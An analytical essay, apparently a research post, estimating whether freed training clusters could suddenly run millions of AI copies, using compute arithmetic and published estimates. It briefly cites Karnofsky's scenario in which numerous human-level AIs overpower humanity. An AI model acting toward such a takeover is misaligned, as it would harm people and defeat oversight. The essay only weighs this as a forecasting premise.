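# Do Freed Training Clusters Create a Sudden Surge of AI Labor?

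## The claim and what is needed to test it

A deployment overhang is existing computing capacity that lets an AI developer run a very large number of copies of a new model as soon as the model exists. Several people who write about advanced AI expect one because training a large model takes vastly more machines than running one copy of it. Once training ends, the developer could use the training machines to run millions of copies as workers almost immediately.

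The effects depend heavily on how many copies there are and how soon they arrive. *Counting AGIs* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong that surveys estimates of the number of copies, suggests that adding a hundred million AI systems, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be similar to doubling the US workforce. Over twenty years, that might look like a long economic boom, but nobody has experienced a change of that size in two weeks.

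### Training, running and counting

The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude consist mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model behaves. Training is the computation that produces the weights. The developer's computers process vast amounts of text and practice problems, adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve the model's output. The final training run produces the released model. Developers also do a lot of other computing for experiments, data generation and models they never release. "Compute" is the field's shorthand for computing capacity or an amount of computing, and "R&D compute" means the compute used for all of this work, including final training runs.

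Inference means running a finished model to produce output. The serving fleet is the set of machines doing this for users at a given time, and each running instance of the model is a copy. Duplicating the weights takes almost no resources, so the number of copies depends on how many machines there are to run them. *Train once, deploy many*, by the research group Epoch AI, examines this property and reports that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each copy needs only a few dozen to run.

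Models read and write text in tokens, which are a little shorter than words. To write one token, the machines perform roughly two arithmetic operations for every weight that the model uses. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A training run's size is the total number of FLOP it takes, and the speed of the cluster that carries it out is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). According to the law blog Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025.

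Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts need a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's whole fleet at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and a million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The unit measures only peak arithmetic. The number of copies of a model that a fleet can run also depends on memory and the links between chips, so two fleets with the same number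 of H100-equivalents may not be able to run the same number of copies.

The number of copies also differs from the number of human workers they are equivalent to, because one person's job might take many copies or a small part of one copy's time. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the tokens that AI systems process in a day with the tokens that a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. The ratio gives a number of human-equivalent workers, but only for tasks that the AI can already do, and readers can easily miss that restriction when someone quotes the number alone.

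### The argument, step by step

Laid out in order, the claim goes like this:

1. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it.
2. The machines that trained the model are free once training ends.
3. Those machines can run the model.
4. There is useful work for all the copies.
5. So the amount of AI labor jumps within days or weeks.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and there is good reason to expect it to stay true. Lukas Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explained why in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). Developers who build a bigger model also train it on more data, so training compute grows roughly with the square of the model's size, while the compute needed to produce a token grows only in proportion to size. The more compute a model takes to train, the more copies of it the training machines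 can run. Finnveden notes that this depends on developers improving models by adding weights and data together.

Premise 2, by contrast, is about what a company decides to do with its machines, which no law of AI scaling determines. *Counting AGIs* lists it as an assumption and describes how it could fail if a developer whose first very capable model is expensive to run keeps training to get the same ability more cheaply. The developers' finances don't settle it either. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, as Epoch AI notes, so idle machines waste a lot of money. That gives them a strong reason to keep the machines busy after a training run, but they could do so by starting the next training run.

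Premise 3 is an engineering question, and Finnveden's remarks lean towards supporting the claim. Specialized hardware matters much more for training than for inference, so many chips could probably run a large model but not train it. It would be odd for a cluster to be able to train a model but not run it, though a training cluster might run the model inefficiently. Premise 4 is about whether customers, researchers, laboratories and software can keep millions of new copies busy.

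The word "jumps" in the conclusion implies a comparison with the developer's existing AI workforce, which none of the premises describe. Premises 1 to 4 could all be true of a developer that was already running tens of millions of copies of an earlier model, so whether the new copies amount to a surge depends on the size of that workforce.

### Who made the claim

The best-known early version comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky argued that AI no smarter than people could still overpower humanity through numbers and resources alone. Karnofsky based the numbers on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates, partly by comparison with the human brain, how much computing it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the economy. Suppose someone trains a system around 2036 that can do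 anything a remote worker can. Karnofsky wrote that, on Cotra's framework, the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

The essay acknowledges discussion with Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and borrows his image of a world that has human-level AI but runs it on only a tiny share of the available computers as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." In that world, anyone who could buy or rent enough machines could set off a surge of AI labor.

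To keep his example concrete, Karnofsky assumed that such an AI would arrive as one system from one massive training run. He acknowledged that this was a simplification, since Cotra's report is a bounding exercise and doesn't literally predict it. The assumption matters a lot because it means nothing comparable is running the day before, so any large number of copies is a surge. If AI instead arrives as a series of widely used models, each somewhat better than the last, then a somewhat weaker model is already in wide use the day before.

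Finnveden drew almost that conclusion from the same arithmetic. If every model comes with enough machines to run a huge number of copies, so did the weaker models before it. AI should therefore change the world through a large amount of mediocre or specialized thinking before it does so by being better than human experts. Finnveden notes that this assumes numbers and speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. Without that assumption, people might go on doing most AI research until a model "gets it" and takes over by a wide margin, which is much closer to a sudden surge.

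*Counting AGIs* collects two further estimates. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, calculated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the chips used to train it, and expected the number to grow about tenfold with each generation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected many millions of human-equivalents soon after the first human-level AI. People often mention the two estimates together, but Aschenbrenner based his on the "inference GPU fleets" of that time, meaning chips for running models. His estimate therefore doesn't depend on premise 2, and could come true even if no training chips were switched to running models.

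The most influential statement of the claim is by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) defines "powerful AI" partly by the claim that the computing resources used to train it "can be repurposed to run millions of instances of it", each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei wrote that this matched the cluster sizes expected by about 2027, and summarized the definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026, Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and asked readers to imagine "say, 50 million people", all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

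Amodei's 50 million is an illustration, and the essay does not derive it from any cluster. "Can be repurposed" describes a possibility, with no date and no promise that a company would do it. In 2024 Amodei also explicitly rejected the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in seconds or days. *Machines of Loving Grace* uses the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so more pilots don't help much if there are no planes left to fly. Extra intelligence is limited in the same way, because experiments take time, data is missing and people have laws and habits. So Amodei, the person most responsible for spreading premises 1 to 3, has serious reservations about premise 4, at least in the short run.

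### Other things people call an overhang

Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), complained that researchers were using the term "overhang" in several ways, and that friends gave different answers when asked what it meant. A reader's comment under the post lists more than half a dozen uses. One is the gap between the computing needed to build an advanced AI and the computing needed to run it, which gives rise to a deployment overhang. Two other uses are common enough to cause confusion.

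In the older usage, computers get cheaper and more plentiful for years before anyone discovers how to build the AI. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* entry describes the result as human-level AI that needs only a small fraction of the hardware easily available, and can therefore spread to countless computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" in this context in *Superintelligence* (2014), when discussing how fast AI might improve after reaching human level. This too produces many copies suddenly, but the cause is the unexpected discovery of an algorithm that can run on computers with many different owners. A deployment overhang requires no such discovery. The developer knows how to build the model, spends a fortune doing it, and has the machines because training required them.

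The other usage comes from debates about pausing AI development. If developers stopped training larger models for some years while chips kept improving, they could quickly make up much of the lost progress once the pause ended. Stein-Perlman's preferred definition fits this case because it measures an overhang by how much developers could enlarge their largest training runs at short notice. The sudden increase is in the size of the next model, not necessarily in the number of copies of the current one.

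A person can accept any one of these and doubt the rest, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. A new algorithm or a good argument against pauses, for example, doesn't show whether the machines that trained a particular model were needed for other work the following week.

### A formula for the jump

The size of the jump is AI labor just after a new model goes to work, divided by AI labor just before. It comes to:

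size of the jump = (1 + F/S) × (w_new / w_old)

S is the serving fleet, and F is the released compute (machines that become available when the training run ends) that the developer actually uses to run the new model. w is the work done per unit of compute, by either the old model or the new one. Just before the change, AI labor is S × w_old. Just after, the serving fleet and the released machines all run the new model, so AI labor is (S + F) × w_new. The formula above is the second amount divided by the first.

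| Symbol | In words | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| F | Released compute that really goes over to running the new model | Premises 2 and 3: are the machines free, and can they do the job? |
| S | Machines already running models for users | The conclusion: a surge compared with what? |
| w_new / w_old | Work per unit of compute, new model against old | Premise 1, through the cost of running a copy, and premise 4, through the usefulness of what the copies do |

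The size of the jump depends on F/S, which compares the released machines with those already at work. The widely quoted number of copies does not appear in this ratio. If a model takes little compute to run, the released machines can run a great many copies, but so can the serving fleet, and the advantage cancels out. Premise 1 can therefore be true by a very large margin while the jump stays small.

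The two brackets in the formula also describe separate events. The first contains the deployment overhang. The second would change even if F were zero, because a developer can run a better model on its existing fleet without freeing any machines. People who see a jump in AI output after a model release could easily attribute it to freed machines when the better model caused it.

Treating w as fixed assumes that twice the computing does twice the work. Epoch AI makes the same assumption in its own model of AI output, on the intuition that twice as many copies should produce twice as much, but lists it among the unrealistic features of its simplified AI economy. If copies start to interfere with each other or run out of good tasks, w_new falls as F grows, which would indicate a problem with premise 4.

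The ratio is undefined for work that the old model could not do at all, because w_old is then zero. Karnofsky's scenario involves such work, since it starts from the first system able to do a remote worker's whole job. The sensible measure for these tasks is the number of human-equivalent workers that S and F together could supply, compared with the number of people who do the work now.

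## Counting the copies a training cluster could run

A footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* contains the shortest calculation of how many workers a new model could supply. Karnofsky assumed that it takes 10^30 FLOP to train the first human-level AI and 10^14 FLOP/s to run one copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years.

Karnofsky took both numbers from Cotra's report and adjusted them for an early arrival, around 2036. He set the computing needed to run each copy at a tenth of the report's central estimate, and the computing needed for training at about ten times what Cotra expects to be available that year. He noted that the central assumptions would give an even larger total.

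The 300 million years are a total across all copies, like person-hours. The number of copies that can run at once depends on the cluster's speed, which follows from how long the training took. If the cluster took a year to perform 10^30 FLOP, it can run about 300 million copies at once. A cluster that did the same training in 100 days is 3.65 times as fast, so it can run about 1.2 billion. One that took three years can run about 100 million.

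Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies "for about a year each" therefore matches the number that could run at once only if training took about a year. The wording also wrongly suggests that the copies would have to stop after a year. The machines still work after performing another 10^30 FLOP, so the copies can keep running for as long as the developer pays the bills and doesn't want the machines for something else.

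Nobody has built the AI in the footnote, so the compute needed to run it is a guess based on the human brain. If that guess is off by a factor of ten, so is the number of copies. Anyone who knows the size of an existing language model can estimate roughly how much compute it needs to run.

### The same count for a language model

A model that uses N weights per token needs 2N operations to process one, two for each weight. N can be much smaller than the total number of weights, because many current models use only some of them for any one token. Kimi K2.6, the Chinese model used as the example in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion for each token.

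Training does the same 2N operations for each token of text, then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about 4N more. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. Running the finished model takes 2N operations per token, so the same amount of computing can process 6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

The number of weights, N, cancels out of the formula. The computing used to train a model on 30 trillion tokens is enough for it to process about 90 trillion more, whether it has 30 billion weights or 3 trillion. A bigger model needs a bigger cluster to train it, but it also needs proportionally more computing for each token it processes. Only D, the number of training tokens, can raise the total, so Finnveden's and Davidson's forecasts of more copies with each generation depend on developers adding training data.

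If the run on 30 trillion tokens took 100 days, the cluster could process 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 900 billion a day. Epoch AI uses two conversion rates to turn tokens into workers. The first treats a token from the model as equal to a token of human thought. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second comes from a study of software tasks that take people a known amount of time, by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so matching a person's eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

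At 240,000 tokens per worker per day, the example cluster could run 3.75 million workers at once. At 800,000 it could run about 1.1 million, and at 8 million only about 110,000. These estimates assume the same machines and model, but they differ by a factor of 33 because nobody knows how many tokens it takes to do a day of human work.

The number of literal copies a cluster can run depends on how fast each one runs. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable. At that speed, 900 billion tokens a day is enough for about 300,000 copies, each running at four times the speed of human thought. Amodei's "millions of instances", each at least ten times as fast as a person, would need over 7 trillion tokens a day for every million instances. That is about eight times what the example cluster can produce, so his figure would require a considerably larger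 cluster or much more training text.

The example also yields far less running time than Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million years. A copy that runs around the clock at human thinking speed processes about 720,000 tokens a day, so 90 trillion tokens is about 340,000 years of running. Relative to the compute needed to run it, Karnofsky's AI receives about 900 times as much training as the language model. His high ratio of training compute to running compute comes from the brain comparison, and no current model comes near it.

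The 6ND rule was made for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict existing text. Developers now follow pretraining with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. The model has to generate each attempt before it can learn from it. Generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes another 6N, so the total is 8N if the developer trains on the token and 2N if the developer discards the attempt. The compute used for each pretraining token could later process three tokens, compared with four for each reinforcement learning token the developer trains on and one for each token the developer discards.

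Reinforcement learning can add a lot to the total. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI reportedly used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it made Grok 4. If the developer in the example did the same, using the same cluster for another 100 days, the total would double to 180 trillion tokens. But the run would have taken 200 days, so the cluster could still process only 900 billion tokens a day, and the number of workers would not change. Reinforcement learning adds workers only if the developer builds a larger cluster for it.

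### Why a chip does less when it serves

This count assumes that the cluster performs as many useful operations per second when running the model as it did in training. It usually performs fewer because models generate text one token at a time.

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the input. All of this text already exists, so the chips can process its tokens in parallel, and the only limit is how fast they can do arithmetic. Training is similar because its text also exists in advance. In decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chips must fetch the weights from memory again for every token, so the limit becomes memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the chip's arithmetic units, and those units are idle much of the time.

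Epoch AI calculates this for Kimi K2.6. At four bits per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can move 576 terabytes a second, so fetching the weights once takes a little under a millisecond, and an answer of 1,000 tokens requires nearly 0.9 seconds of fetching. With only one user, the rack does almost no arithmetic in that time. Operators therefore serve many users at once, so each fetch produces a token for each of them. With inputs of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a rack needs about 870 simultaneous users before arithmetic becomes the limit again.

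Operators have other ways to use the idle arithmetic capacity. They can process the next users' inputs while the model generates current answers. They can also have a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check those predictions in one pass, which Epoch AI thinks raises overall output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Real chips, however, run below their maximum speeds. Epoch AI's calculation best matched 111 benchmark runs when it assumed that chips reached 65% of their maximum arithmetic speed and only 30% of their maximum memory bandwidth.

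Long inputs slow decode, because for each new token the chips also have to fetch a stored record of everything the model has read so far. This matters for AI workers, which often read a great deal of code before writing any. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips write one-fortieth as many tokens per second when inputs are 128,000 tokens long as when they are 8,000. Most of that drop comes from counting only the tokens the model writes. If input tokens count too, the chips still process a little over a third as many tokens per second as they do with the shorter inputs.

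In its estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI assumed that serving achieves 5% to 30% of a chip's maximum speed. Its later figures for Kimi K2.6 work out at about 27% with the short inputs and 10% with the longest, which fits. Large training runs often manage around 40%. If the example run did, the number of workers has to come down by a factor of between 1.3 and 8:

| Tokens per worker per day | Workers if serving matched training | Serving at 30% of maximum | Serving at 5% of maximum |
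|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 3.75 million | 2.8 million | 470,000 |
| 800,000 | 1.1 million | 840,000 | 140,000 |
| 8 million | 110,000 | 84,000 | 14,000 |

So this cluster provides millions of workers only if a token from the model is worth as much as a token of human thought and the developer serves the model efficiently.

The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic. Recent chips do 4-bit arithmetic faster than 8-bit, and a developer can often train a model in 8-bit and serve it in 4-bit, which raises the maximum that the percentages refer to. Serving is also quickly becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of compute was therefore doing about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A more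 careful count would include memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic, as the scenario *AI 2027* did.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI made the best-known count for a real company, estimating how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. It used press reports to put OpenAI's total computing at around 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which about 44%, or 480,000, ran models for users. At the utilization above, those 480,000 perform about 10^25 useful FLOP a day.

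Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 billion to 300 billion weights per token, so each token takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. That gives 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI checked this against an estimate from usage. ChatGPT was probably handling around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for the software companies that use OpenAI's models directly, the total is 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion a day. Google had reported a comparable amount, around 35 trillion.

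At 240,000 tokens per worker, 19 trillion tokens would equal about 80 million workers. At the rates from METR's tasks, they would equal 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI didn't want to rely on either estimate. The first makes the strong assumption that all tokens are equal. The second is based on software tasks, which may be unusually demanding, while GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need. Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Within that interval, OpenAI could have fewer digital workers than a large retailer has staff, or more than the whole US workforce.

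Epoch AI compared this with the older method, which divides a company's computing power by that of a brain. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, then 10^25 FLOP a day is enough to run about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes that as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, although 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. With Karnofsky's 10^14 FLOP/s, the same machines would run about a million.

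The restriction to tasks the models can already do matters a lot, because most jobs include things GPT-5 couldn't do with any amount of computing. The estimate is closer to a measure of capacity, like the number of pages a printing plant could print in a day. As models improve, the estimate applies to more jobs, even if the number of workers stays the same.

The 7 million is also an estimate for the machines that were already serving users (S in the formula for the jump), so it measures the existing workforce rather than the size of a coming surge.

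### Models that think for longer

The count so far is based on a fixed number of tokens per task. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, developers have improved results by having models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more tokens. Ord argues that this undermines the idea of millions of copies. If a model reaches a new level of ability by using 100 times as much computing per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks as they could with an equally capable model that didn't need the extra reasoning, so the model's effect on the world on the day of release would be correspondingly smaller.

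He adds that it may be more natural to picture the same number of copies, each working 100 times more slowly. An AI that Amodei expects to run at 10 to 100 times human speed might then run at human speed or slower. The copies would do the same amount of work per day either way, but for urgent work, many slow copies could be much less useful than a few fast ones.

Ord's 1% is a bit too low for comparing extra thinking with extra pretraining as ways to reach the same ability. He cites an estimate that using ten times more computing per task improves a model about as much as three to ten times more pretraining. A hundredfold increase in thinking would then replace a pretraining run 9 to 100 times larger. Such a run would normally produce a model with 3 to 10 times as many weights, which needs 3 to 10 times as much computing per token. The thinking model would therefore do 3% to 10% as many tasks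 as the larger model on the same chips. In practice, the larger run would also have required a bigger cluster, and the developer could have used those extra chips to run more copies of the larger model, which shifts the comparison back in Ord's favor.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reached a similar conclusion in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, working from money instead of tokens. OpenAI was then spending about $5 billion a year on computing, or $570,000 an hour. If that tripled every year for three years, it would reach about $15 million an hour. Suppose the first AIs as good as top human experts cost $3,000 an hour, ten times the experts' $300, and work four times as many hours. Then $15 million an hour pays for about 20,000 human-equivalent workers. Earlier estimates had put the number at tens or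 hundreds of millions.

Greenblatt's estimate depends most on his assumption that the first expert-level AIs will cost ten times as much as human experts. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, on the tasks it can do, does an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, compared with perhaps $50 to $100 for the engineer. If the first expert-level AIs cost a tenth as much as experts, Greenblatt's figure would rise from 20,000 to 2 million. He expects them to cost more because a developer in a hurry will try expensive methods of reaching a new ability before anyone has found cheap ones. But he also points out that a developer might not want to use those methods widely. If less thinking still gives decent results, it may be better to run many cheaper workers than a few brilliant ones.

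The usual reply to both of them is that running costs soon fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with much of Ord's analysis but objects that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses a large collection of benchmark prices, finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in cost disappears in two to three years. Greenblatt accepts the point and expects even faster progress. He cites GPT-4o mini, which cost about a hundredth as much as GPT-4 and arrived roughly a year and a half after GPT-4's training. That is about a twentyfold improvement per year, though he admits he chose a striking case.

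I doubt that this rescues the sudden surge. -->

Falling prices take years to restore the number of copies, while a deployment overhang concerns the first few weeks. Part of the fall also comes from competition between sellers and from better hardware, neither of which lets a given cluster run more copies. Greenblatt calculates that even if efficiency improved fiftyfold in a year, going from 20,000 workers to a million would take the whole year. He still thinks the expensive phase could last three months or less. At fiftyfold a year, three months would only bring the number to about 53,000, so the shorter phase requires the AIs themselves to speed up the research a great deal.

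More tokens per task doesn't always mean fewer workers, though. If a model uses 100 times as many tokens because the job takes a person 100 times as long, the number of human-equivalent workers hasn't changed. Ord's argument applies when the model thinks longer about the same job. The rates based on METR's tasks also already include GPT-5's thinking, so anyone who divides them by 100 needs a reason to believe the next model will think 100 times longer than GPT-5 did.

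### How many tokens a task takes

Tokens per task appear to vary too much for a single conversion rate between tokens and workers. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. Solving a problem as an agent took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. A cluster running either of them would provide far fewer workers than one running GPT-5, even if the chips processed tokens equally fast.

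When a model attempted the same problem repeatedly, its longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as its shortest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. The extra tokens often achieved nothing, because in the longer runs the model kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Human working time was a poor guide to token use. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. This weakens any conversion that assumes a steady number of tokens per human hour.

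Most of the tokens were input, because an agent sends its whole history back through the model at every step. The chips can store their results for text they have already processed and reuse them for much of this input, so counting every input token at 2N operations overstates the computation required.

Figures from Meta show how much difference this makes. Epoch AI reports that the company's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million each per day. At that rate, the example cluster could supply only about 38,000 people, before any allowance for slower serving. If each 1,000 tokens of output came with 25,000 of input, and the chips had already processed four-fifths of that input, only about 5.4 million tokens per person per day would need full processing. The cluster could then supply about 170,000 people. These people use AI alongside their own work, so the figure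 isn't a count of digital workers, but it does suggest that the bottom rows of the table are more realistic than the top one.

Usage is also rising fast. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user in its research department generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from more tasks and how much from more tokens per task.

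Evidence on whether newer models use fewer tokens per task is mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models from several generations far larger token budgets than usual, between 5 million and 100 million per attempt. On four of six benchmarks, covering hacking, medicine and two kinds of software work, newer models needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve. The hardest mathematics and expert knowledge questions showed no clear reduction. Newer models improved more consistently in the number of tasks they could solve, and many of the newly solvable tasks were hard.

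Extra tokens helped a lot on some of those hard tasks. Raising the budget for research-level mathematics problems from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the share solved by about 12 percentage points on average. On one of the software benchmarks, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. The example cluster could make 900,000 attempts a day at 1 million tokens each, or 90,000 at 10 million. A developer with difficult research problems would have good reason to make fewer attempts with more tokens each, but one with routine programming work would not.

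Another problem with calling the copies workers is that adding more of them doesn't always produce proportionally more progress. METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a public contest in which people had already made dozens of improvements. It estimated that human contributors achieve each further 1% improvement for roughly $2,500 of labor. The older agents, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, and they were better value than people at small budgets. But their progress slowed as spending rose, and by the time it reached about $3,000, if not sooner, people were the better value. Most of the agents' costs were for experiments, and METR thinks a better setup would be cheaper without changing the result much.

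METR compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the improvements within its reach, and a second copy of the same agent can reach only the same ones. Copies working on separate problems avoid this because each has its own tree. Dividing a cluster's tokens by the tokens in a working day therefore gives a more reliable estimate for a developer with a great many small, separate tasks than for one who wants to put a million copies on a single hard problem.

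## How much computing a finished training run releases

The worker counts above apply to a whole training cluster that switches to running the new model. Under Premise 2, such a cluster is free when training ends. The amount of computing this would release depends on how many of the developer's R&D machines were working on the final run, and final runs take a smaller part of the R&D budget than people often assume.

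*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent on all their R&D compute with what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final runs of the models they released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers much smaller than OpenAI, published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

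| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Models counted | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | Released April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | Released in 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | Released October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

The models come from a slightly later period than the spending because developers pay for training some months before they release a model. Denain and Wu priced most of the runs by dividing the estimated FLOP by a chip's actual speed to get chip-hours, then multiplying by a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They didn't know the exact utilization or rent, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values.

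All three shares are rough. OpenAI's $5 billion comes from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year is a projection. The reports put research compute at $1 billion after spreading the cost over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two, so it doubled the figure. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models and falls to 12.2% without them (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%). Z.ai's total leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share may be lower. The cost of reinforcement learning is also uncertain, because the article assumes 5% to 20% utilization in one place and 1% to 10% in another. The lower range would make that part of a run two or three times as expensive.

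Denain and Wu also warn that their shares measure spending, and that final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending because they use chips more efficiently than experiments do. Spending is still the better measure for the deployment overhang, because rent pays for chip-hours, and a chip that a researcher leaves half idle between experiments is as unavailable for other work as one running at full speed.

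### Annual shares and the machines in use at one time

It is easy to read 9.6% as the share of OpenAI's research machines that come free when a run finishes. But it is a share of a whole year's spending, and a run that lasts only part of the year must use more machines while it lasts:

share of R&D machines during the run = share of the year's R&D compute / fraction of the year the run takes

If a run uses 10% of a year's R&D compute and finishes within one quarter, it occupies 10% / 0.25 = 40% of the R&D machines. Spread over nine months, the same run would occupy 13%. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that there are economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months.

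The 40% figure assumes a steady budget, but no leading developer has one. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. If spending grows smoothly at fourfold a year, only about 14% of a year's total falls in the first quarter and 39% in the last. A run that takes 10% of the annual total would occupy about 72% of the R&D machines if it ran from January to March, but 26% if it ran from October to December.

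GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, allows a check against a real run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. At $2 an hour, a $5 billion budget would cover renting about 285,000 H100s all year, so the run occupied between 14% and 35% of the R&D machines. If it used 63,000 chips for 120 days, near the middle of both ranges, it took about 7% of the year's R&D compute and 22% of the machines. The same budget covers fewer chips when rent is higher, so the run's share of the machines would range from 21% to 53% at $3 an hour and from 11% to 26% at $1.50.

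So the share of compute released is larger than the annual share, in this case by a factor of about three. Even so, most of OpenAI's R&D machines were probably running other workloads when the run ended.

More recent runs may release a smaller share of a company's computing. GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments. OpenAI had found that improving the later stages of training gave better results than repeating a run of GPT-4.5's size. Its fleet was also growing. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that by the end of 2025 OpenAI was using at least a tenth of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have been at most 5% of its capacity. However, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, which would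 push the share back up.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these were the most capable models available. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. That costs $140 million at $2 an hour, and about 32,000 H100s could finish it in three months.

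Josh You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. More than half of its compute bill went to R&D earlier in the year (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If half of the $10 billion went to R&D, that money would rent about 1.1 million H100s, and the run would occupy 3% of them. If half the run's operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, it would need about 80,000 H100s, or 7%. The share would be even higher if McCandlish's figure leaves out part of the reinforcement learning. Spending that grows fourfold in a year grows by about 12% a month, so the end of a typical Claude run may release fewer machines than Anthropic adds in an ordinary month.

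The exceptions to "most" could be the runs that matter here. A developer might make an unusually large run to produce the first AI able to do a remote worker's whole job, as Karnofsky imagined, and that run could use far more of the developer's machines.

### What takes the machines next

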